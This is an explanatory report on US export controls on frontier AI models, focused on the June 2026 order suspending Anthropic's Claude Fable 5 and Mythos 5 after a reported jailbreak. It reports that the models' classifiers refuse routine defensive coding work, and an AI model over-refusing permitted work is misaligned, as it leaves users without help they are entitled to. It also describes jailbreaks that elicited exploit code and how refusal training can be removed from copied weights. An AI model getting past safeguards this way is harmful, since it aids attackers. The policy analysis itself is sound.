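# Export controls on frontier AI models and the role of safety evidence

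## Export controls and frontier models: the basic terms

An export control is a law that requires government permission before a listed item, or knowledge of it, can be sent to certain places or people or put to certain uses. Countries have long had such laws for weapons, machine tools, chemicals and computer chips. In June 2026 the United States applied one to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted the order 18 days later, once new safeguards against misuse were in place.

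The episode tied a rule about who may receive a technology to evidence of how well that technology resists misuse. With every stronger model, governments will again have to decide how much weight to give safety evidence when choosing who abroad may use it.

### Item, destination, user, use

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most civilian technology with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Other departments handle some related fields, such as defence services (the State Department) and the technology for producing nuclear material (the Energy Department). The EAR typically apply to "dual-use" items, which BIS describes as having civil applications as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. One example is a fermenter, which can be used to grow a vaccine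 or a pathogen.

Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. Whether a licence is required depends on five kinds of fact set out in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

Gravity meters are used in oil prospecting, but also have uses in submarine and missile navigation. An exporter selling one looks it up on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive items, and finds it under entry 6A007. The entry lists the reasons for control, which are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons. An X where the row and column meet means that the sale needs a licence,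 unless a standing exception applies. Exporters normally classify their own goods, but BIS must classify an item for anyone who asks. An exporter who misclassifies an item is not excused for lacking a required licence.

Goods that are not on the list are classed as EAR99, and the exporter can skip the Country Chart for them. The exporter must still check the user and the use, because those checks apply to every item under the EAR. For example, an ordinary office computer can need a licence if the seller knows that the buyer runs a missile programme.

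Safety, meaning how well a product resists misuse, is not one of the five facts, so it can be considered only as part of one of them (most naturally, what the item is) or through the terms of a licence.

A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which says it examines the item, its end use and the reliability of each party, and reviews any available intelligence. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. The June order lasted less than a third of that time. A licence covers only the transaction, or series of transactions, described in the application. BIS can approve part of a request, and *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations lets it attach conditions. Breaking a condition is a violation, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice. Conditions are one obvious way to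 impose a safety requirement. In principle, BIS could license a model for a foreign hospital group on the condition that certain safeguards stay switched on.

BIS's *Penalties* gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and $1 million per export control violation, which the U.S. Code reserves for wilful acts. In January 2025, the administrative maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large firm, the limit based on transaction value matters more. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over exports to a listed party, and Cadence, which sells chip-design software, settled for $95 million in 2025. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which bars the firm from every transaction under the EAR and makes it unlawful for others to take part in an export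 with it.

### A list for everyone, a letter for one company

BIS usually publishes its licence requirements, which bind every exporter. The Commerce Control List names controlled items, and the Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single firm without publishing a rule. It does this by sending an "is-informed" letter, which notifies the firm that it needs a licence for specified items going to specified destinations or customers.

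In guidance to industry, BIS (2024) explained that each such letter specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy by which BIS will judge applications, and the way to apply. The letter binds only the company that receives it, but it binds that company fully, with the same penalties as any published requirement. (BIS sends milder letters as well. A "red flag" letter warns a firm that a customer may have passed goods on illegally, and leaves the firm to resolve the doubt before it sells to that customer again.)

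The advantage of a letter is speed. In 2022, BIS wrote to chip companies some weeks before it published its broad October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Fischer, the lawyer in the headline, complained that the letters covered items that were not on any control list and that a company that received a letter might have to compete with one that had not.

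Acting without a published rule also disadvantages outsiders, who can normally read such a rule and often comment on it. The June 2026 order reached Anthropic by letter. Three days later, Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that the government had not released the order, so the public knew its scope and reasons mostly secondhand. Hoefer worries more that decisions of this kind will accumulate as precedents until they work like a rule that nobody deliberately wrote. This description of the risk seems right, but it does not show that rulemaking would have been workable in an emergency, and Hoefer grants that events often move faster than rulemaking.

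### Why a conversation in California can be an export

The legal meaning of "export" is broader than the everyday one. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, as well as the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The second case is a "deemed export." "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

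Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in a spoken or written exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives an oral briefing as an example. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled design to a colleague from Bangalore who is in the country on a work visa, this counts in law as an export of the design to India, even though both people are in the United States. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* gives the reason that no method of passing on sensitive know-how works better than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

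A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee, so foreign tourists, students and diplomats all count. Nationality is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian citizen who has since settled permanently in Britain counts as British. An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign person only if sending it to that person's country would need one. The Export Administration Regulations do not regulate hiring as such. They also do not cover published information or fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published, so a university seminar can usually admit foreign attendees without a licence.

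How far these rules apply to AI models is disputed. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. A model doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and its answer to a question fits even less well. Hoefer writes that the regulations can deal with the release of a file or a dataset, but that when anyone can call a service at any hour, it is unclear what the export is.

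### Two ways to deliver a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

One way to deliver a model is to hand over a copy of the weights. A developer can give a copy to a single customer or post the file for anyone to download, in which case the model is called open-weight. The other way is remote access, in which the weights stay on someone else's servers and the user reaches them through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). "Remote access" can also mean renting the use of distant chips.

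A developer that runs a model on its own servers can intervene at each step of a request. When a user in Nairobi types a question into an app, the app sends it to the developer's servers, where software identifies the account and a filter screens the text. The model computes an answer there, a filter may screen that too, and only the text of the answer goes back to the user. The developer can log the exchange, close the account, tighten the filter overnight or switch off the whole service.

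If the same user has the file instead, they don't have to run the account check or the filters, which are separate programs. The model will still refuse certain requests because that behavior was trained into the weights, but a user with some skill can remove it with further training. The developer also can't take the file back. The same model can therefore be well guarded on the developer's servers but hardly guarded as a file, so a test of the server safeguards is poor evidence about a copy in someone else's hands.

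Even with only remote access, a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model that acquires some of the first one's abilities. This is called distillation. It doesn't require a copy of the weights, the individual questions can be harmless, and the developer can't take back answers it has already sent. Weight transfers and remote access can also overlap. If a developer installs a model in its own data centre in another country, the weights have crossed a border, but users there still have only remote access.

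BIS drafted controls on model weights before it acted against a model that people accessed remotely. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, presumably because a licence achieves little when anyone can download something as good. The amount of computation used in training triggered the requirement, not any test of how the model behaved. The rule was never tested in practice because BIS announced in May 2025, under a new administration, that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it.

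### Safeguards, and ways of checking them

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers build some into the model itself, mainly by training it to refuse such requests. Others work outside the model, such as account monitoring and the filters just described. These filters, called safety classifiers, are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful.

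A frontier model's safeguards resemble those of a pharmacy, where the pharmacist has learned to refuse certain requests, software flags suspicious orders, and a register records who bought what. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, as a forged prescription gets one drug, while a universal jailbreak, more like a stolen prescription pad, unlocks a whole class of behaviours.

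Safety verification is any check, by someone able to judge, of a claim that a model or its safeguards are safe. One such check is trying to break the safeguards. Another is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, for example whether it can complete a simulated attack on a computer network. An alignment audit investigates whether a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain or predict its behaviour.

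The word "safe" can blur the differences between what a model is able to do, what it refuses to do, and what aims it has. Evidence that a model is safe in one of these respects does not show that it is safe in the others. For example, a model may be able to break into a network, refuse nearly every request to do so, and still have an aim that its developer never intended.

### Who does the testing

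Two government bodies matter most here, though neither issues export licences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department like BIS, evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer notes that it has also examined what models can do with their safeguards removed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Both were called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and older writing uses that name.

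In the United States, the people who test models and the people who license exports work for the same department. According to Hoefer, no published standard in June 2026 stated which test findings lead to which export restrictions. Under such a standard, evidence of safety might determine whether a model needs a licence at all, or only the terms on which a foreign customer gets one. It might also make no difference, if the government wants to keep the model from a rival state however well its developer guards it.

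## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute between the government and Anthropic began with an earlier model. In April 2026 the company gave selected firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and chain them into working attacks. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it offered access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first 12 partners were all US technology or financial firms, and that Anthropic added about 40 US software companies after consulting the security agencies.

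Officials became uneasy when Glasswing expanded abroad. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, but the company later told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post account relayed by Herrera and Nolan. Wired identified the firm as SK Telecom, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* in Tom's Hardware. SK Telecom says there is no basis for linking it to China, and a source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted a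 restriction before anyone had reported a bypass.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Because of this dispute, some observers suspected that the June order was a reprisal. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

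### The release and the Amazon report

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had set Fable's safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a prompt that slipped past them would usually reach only material in this "safety margin", well short of anything dangerous.

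Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break these safeguards before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that narrow jailbreaks would be found. It planned to catch them by monitoring, and began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to do this.

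It is less clear whether the government agreed to the release. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had told officials the date several times and that they did not object. In a Reuters report published by The Straits Times (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026), a person close to the company made the stronger claim that the government had approved the deployment. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. On the other side, several sources told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of Trump's new executive order on AI, which set up voluntary testing before release.

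Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the company reported it to Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because such attacks could threaten banks. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

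On this account, the warning was almost accidental. However, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model, and Nolan treats the question as open. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Axios's sources said that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

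### June 12

Officials and Anthropic sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early that day and tried without success to get it to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not explain. An official told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

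Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an is-informed letter, so it bound Anthropic alone. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, which quotes a copy of the letter. The requirement applied to allied countries as well as rivals, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would last until further notice, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

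The reason for the order is less clear. Reuters reported, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a type of misuse that export law covers without saying why he expected it. Whether export law also covers remote access to a model is disputed. Officials discussed the jailbreak with Anthropic and the press.

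Anthropic switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can often guess which country a customer is in, but it can't easily tell that an engineer working in Boston is French. The problem was presumably smaller for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew every organisation that used it. But those organisations also employ foreigners, so a licence would still have been necessary for some of their staff.

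The government may have wanted the complete shutdown. A US official later told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively forced the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the wording about foreign persons was a way to withdraw the product from Americans as well. The order would also be weak evidence of which foreigners the government thought dangerous.

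### The officials' complaint about Anthropic

Officials described the order as a response to Anthropic's behaviour as much as to the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and that its dealings with the administration had created a lack of trust and damaged the relationship. The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House shared the view that Anthropic knew what the government expected of the release and could have avoided the order by engaging more deeply. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident", and that nothing would have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

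Another official told Axios on the night of the order that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and wrote the letter when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort. Politico also reported that Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision.

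Sacks published a similar account under his own name on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused. He added that Anthropic had chosen to keep its consumer product running despite publicly putting safety first, and that it had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the opening of his post, where he says he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. His account is therefore second-hand, although he was well placed to give it.

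Anthropic says it never refused to fix anything. In its June 12 statement, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that by this standard no developer could release a new model. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

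In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Anthropic declined because it thought the finding was minor. The accounts differ on whether the company also refused to fix the problem, and on whether it had the details and time to do so. A developer can switch off a model in 90 minutes but can hardly train and test a new classifier in that time. So if the company's sources are right about the timing, "fix it or withdraw it" meant withdrawal in practice.

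The officials' complaint about attitude still has some merit. Anthropic had told governments for months that abilities like those of Mythos were too dangerous for the public, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using them. An official who had believed the company would expect it to be alarmed by even a small gap in those safeguards.

### One source on China

On June 13 Semafor published another explanation. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim rests on one unnamed person. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which group it was, how it had gained access, or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations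 about the jailbreak and the controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China.

The story changed somewhat in retelling. Nolan attributed it to "sources" and wrote that the group was suspected of having used the bypass that Amazon discovered, a connection that Albergotti's article, as updated that evening, does not make. The claim may also be a garbled version of the concern about the Korean telecommunications firm, which the Post reported separately. Lutnick's letter does not settle the matter, because the reported passage about Chinese and Russian users concerns only what they might do.

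If the suspicion was correct, the order would have less to do with Fable's safeguards. A group that had access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, would not have needed to bypass Fable's.

### Two weeks in Washington

On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by then, and on Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department. Those talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place, a result Herrera and Nolan describe as an impasse.

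One cause may have been the government's initial demand. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards for Fable that nobody could bypass. Many AI security specialists say that no model has such safeguards and that nobody knows how to build them. No test result could have satisfied that demand. By June 18, Politico was reporting a possible deal under which the two sides would also develop a way to judge which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger, a question that evidence could help answer.

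The best account of what followed comes from the US official who spoke to Axios in July. The government had run its own tests once it saw that the problem needed attention. Anthropic at first wanted to prove that it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, became more involved as the talks became technical. According to another source, he could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behaved under stress.

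Lutnick first relaxed the order on June 26, in a letter to Brown. He wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and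 agencies after block*, citing its copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick kept the other requirements in force and reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable and the bypass had concerned Fable's safeguards. Fable stayed offline until July 1. The government therefore seems to have relied mainly on who the users were, at least for Mythos. Lutnick's "appropriate safeguards" may have included controls on access at the listed organisations, but his meaning is unclear from the published extracts.

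### What the bypass had produced

Anthropic described Amazon's findings most fully on June 30. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, but not the code.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that all eight models it tested on the demonstration task produced the same demonstration as Fable, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If these results are right, the order did not keep anyone from obtaining what the Amazon report contained,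 because other models, including a Chinese one, could provide it.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask. The signatories of the open letter also argued that the bypass applied to other models, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*, though it is unclear how many had read the report.

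Such a comparison shows only that other models can match the results Amazon recorded, not how much more someone could get out of Fable with the same technique. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and reached only into the safety margin. This is the most important factual disagreement in the case. If the officials are right, it hardly matters that Haiku could reproduce a few examples. Fox's article gives no example to support their claim, whereas Anthropic has at least named its tests and the models it used.

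The officials also had an argument that did not depend on the examples. One told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none of them reached the level of Mythos. Sacks argued that a bypass which lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. On this view, the bypass matters even if people have so far used it only for trivial things. Hoefer calls this a capability-based approach, because the presence of a dangerous ability triggers the control whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's reply belongs to what he calls an incremental-risk approach, which is based on how much a model adds to what an adversary can already do.

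Both approaches still require knowing what a gap in the classifiers would expose. Anthropic built Fable's classifiers so that a small gap would expose harmless material, and it says that no tester has found a way to reach the rest. Outsiders can test that claim, and the government would have learned more from such a test than from either side's description of the Amazon report.

### The new classifier and CAISI's tests

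Although Anthropic thought the finding minor, it trained an improved safety classifier to block the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the user is notified and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8.

The figure covers only one known technique. A classifier trained against a particular behaviour should do well when tested on it, but the result does not show how well Fable would resist a method nobody has tried. Anthropic does not claim that it does, and says it expects further jailbreaks. It has started a programme through which outside researchers can report them.

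Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. A programmer trying to find out why a login page crashes may now get an answer from the weaker model. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* noted that some security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work, and the classifier will probably make that problem worse.

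Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, the user may get much the same help from it. The classifier closes a gap in Fable's safeguards, as the officials had asked, but if Anthropic's comparison is sound, it does little to reduce the help available to an attacker.

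CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but the official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes. Both accounts can be true, since safeguards can be very strong in general and still have a gap that an examiner wants closed. But Anthropic's statement covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If CAISI thought the old ones were extraordinarily strong, its tests did not show that Fable was badly protected on June 12.

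Neither Anthropic nor the official says how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, or what result would have been good enough. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it was checking the product while its own secretary was negotiating the product's return. Its findings may still be right, and it had worked with Anthropic on testing for nearly two years. But outsiders have to take the verdict on trust, and they know it mostly from Anthropic's account.

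### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a strong word here, because the government's executive order earlier that month had avoided a licensing system. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

The return of Mythos 5 was more limited. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations based on the June 26 letter, and said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for the wider group of American and foreign Glasswing partners. The licence requirement no longer applied, but in practice foreign organisations still had to wait for the company and the government to reach an understanding.

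Anthropic published four commitments alongside the announcement:

- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- When it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
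- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. (It has also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.)

Lutnick listed the terms differently in his letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity to the government. The two lists are similar, but "any malicious activity" is broader than the significant misuse in Anthropic's list. Anthropic presents its commitments as an extension of voluntary work, but Lutnick wrote that the department could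 reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet them or if circumstances changed.

### How much the evidence decided

There is a good case that testing decided when Fable returned. The government ran its own tests, its examiners rejected a first repair, and the model came back after a second. Officials could have accepted the first repair if they had wanted only a show of submission. The outcome also matches Sacks's public statement on June 13 that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

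The evidence explains less of the rest. Lutnick's stated reason on June 12 was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models. A filter that blocks one technique makes Fable slightly less useful to such users, but it doesn't identify them or keep them out. An official had also told Axios on the first night that the models must stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. That reason would have expired once those systems were hardened, whatever Anthropic did to its safeguards. The promises about future models also cannot have come from a test of Fable 5.

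Both sides also had reasons to settle. A private funding round in May had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed confidentially to go public. Bove points out that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products at will. The US official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood that it needed to be on the same side as the government. The administration faced a public protest from security experts and complaints from allied politicians that they had lost a tool their hospitals and companies were using. None of this proves that the tests were a formality, but officials had complained loudly about trust, and a set of commitments could address that complaint in a way that a classifier could not.

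Anthropic probably had to satisfy both the examiners and Lutnick before Fable could return, with Lutnick needing assurance about the company's future conduct. It is impossible to say how much each requirement mattered without the test results and a record of the talks. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the order but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record on AI showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. The next developer to receive such a letter will know that a fix and a promise were enough for Anthropic, but will not know what score its own safeguards would need.

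## What counts as exporting a model

A government that wants to keep a frontier model from people abroad can control the model's weights or remote use of the model. It can also control remote use of chips, so that a foreign company can't rent the computing power to train or run its own model.

Since January 2025, the United States has tried to control model weights, remote use of models, and chips in foreign data centres. BIS wrote a licence requirement for weights but never enforced it. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted remote use of two models for 18 days. A rule on chips in foreign data centres has been in force since November 19, 2026. As of December 2026, no published export rule requires a licence merely because a foreigner uses an AI model over the internet, although BIS could restrict such use by sending another letter.

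### The weights: entry 4E091

BIS explained why it chose to control a model's weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or a rival can work them out, but the weights come from a long and expensive training run and are much harder to reproduce. BIS also argued that any copy stored abroad adds some risk of theft or diversion, even if a vetted company in an allied country holds it. The rule therefore required a licence for every destination.

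It did this by adding entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. For closed models, the threshold of 10^26 computing operations covered both the original training and later fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but that the most advanced ones soon might.

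Open weights were exempt. The entry also exempted a model that a company made by training an open model further, without releasing the new weights, if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. If the open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, for example, a company could add roughly 3 × 10^25 without bringing its own version under the control.

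Closed models trained with less compute than the largest open model were also exempt, so the threshold would have risen whenever someone published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened an American export control by publishing such a model.

BIS intended to refuse most licence applications, but it planned to approve exports to 18 places, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan (full list in Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). A Chinese-owned company in one of these places would not have received the same favourable treatment. Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over large models trained abroad on chips subject to US regulations, so a French developer could have needed American permission to send its own weights to Brazil.

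Nobody ever had to comply with these provisions, because BIS announced two days before the May 15, 2025 compliance date that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed entry 4E091 and the provision on foreign models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. The entry was still on the list when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but he did not rely on it. It would have been of little use to him, because a control on weights does not affect customers who never receive them.

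Since the removal, no entry on the list names model weights. Sending a weights file abroad is still an export, and the general checks on dangerous users and uses presumably still apply.

### Is a model controlled technology?

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of them reaching military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia. To control everyone's use of Fable under these provisions, Commerce had to claim that the regulations cover the model, that answering a prompt releases it, and that the provisions allow a worldwide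 requirement.

News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence for the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" of the models. The quoted parts do not mention prompts, and a lawyer could read them as covering only the weights. Anthropic read them as covering all access, and the government evidently did too. Lutnick's letter of June 26 let selected organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, which would have been unnecessary if only transferring the weights counted as an export.

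The statute defines "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, software or other technology. Instructions for making a turbine blade clearly qualify, but a general-purpose model is a harder case because its weights don't describe any particular product. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify which items Fable or Mythos is necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI of this kind.

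Commerce could fairly answer that section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, so the department would not have to show that a model is technology if it could show that the model is software. That argument doesn't help with section 4817, which requires an emerging or foundational technology. The weights themselves probably pass either test. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control law, but notes that a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers the company might need to fix the problem.

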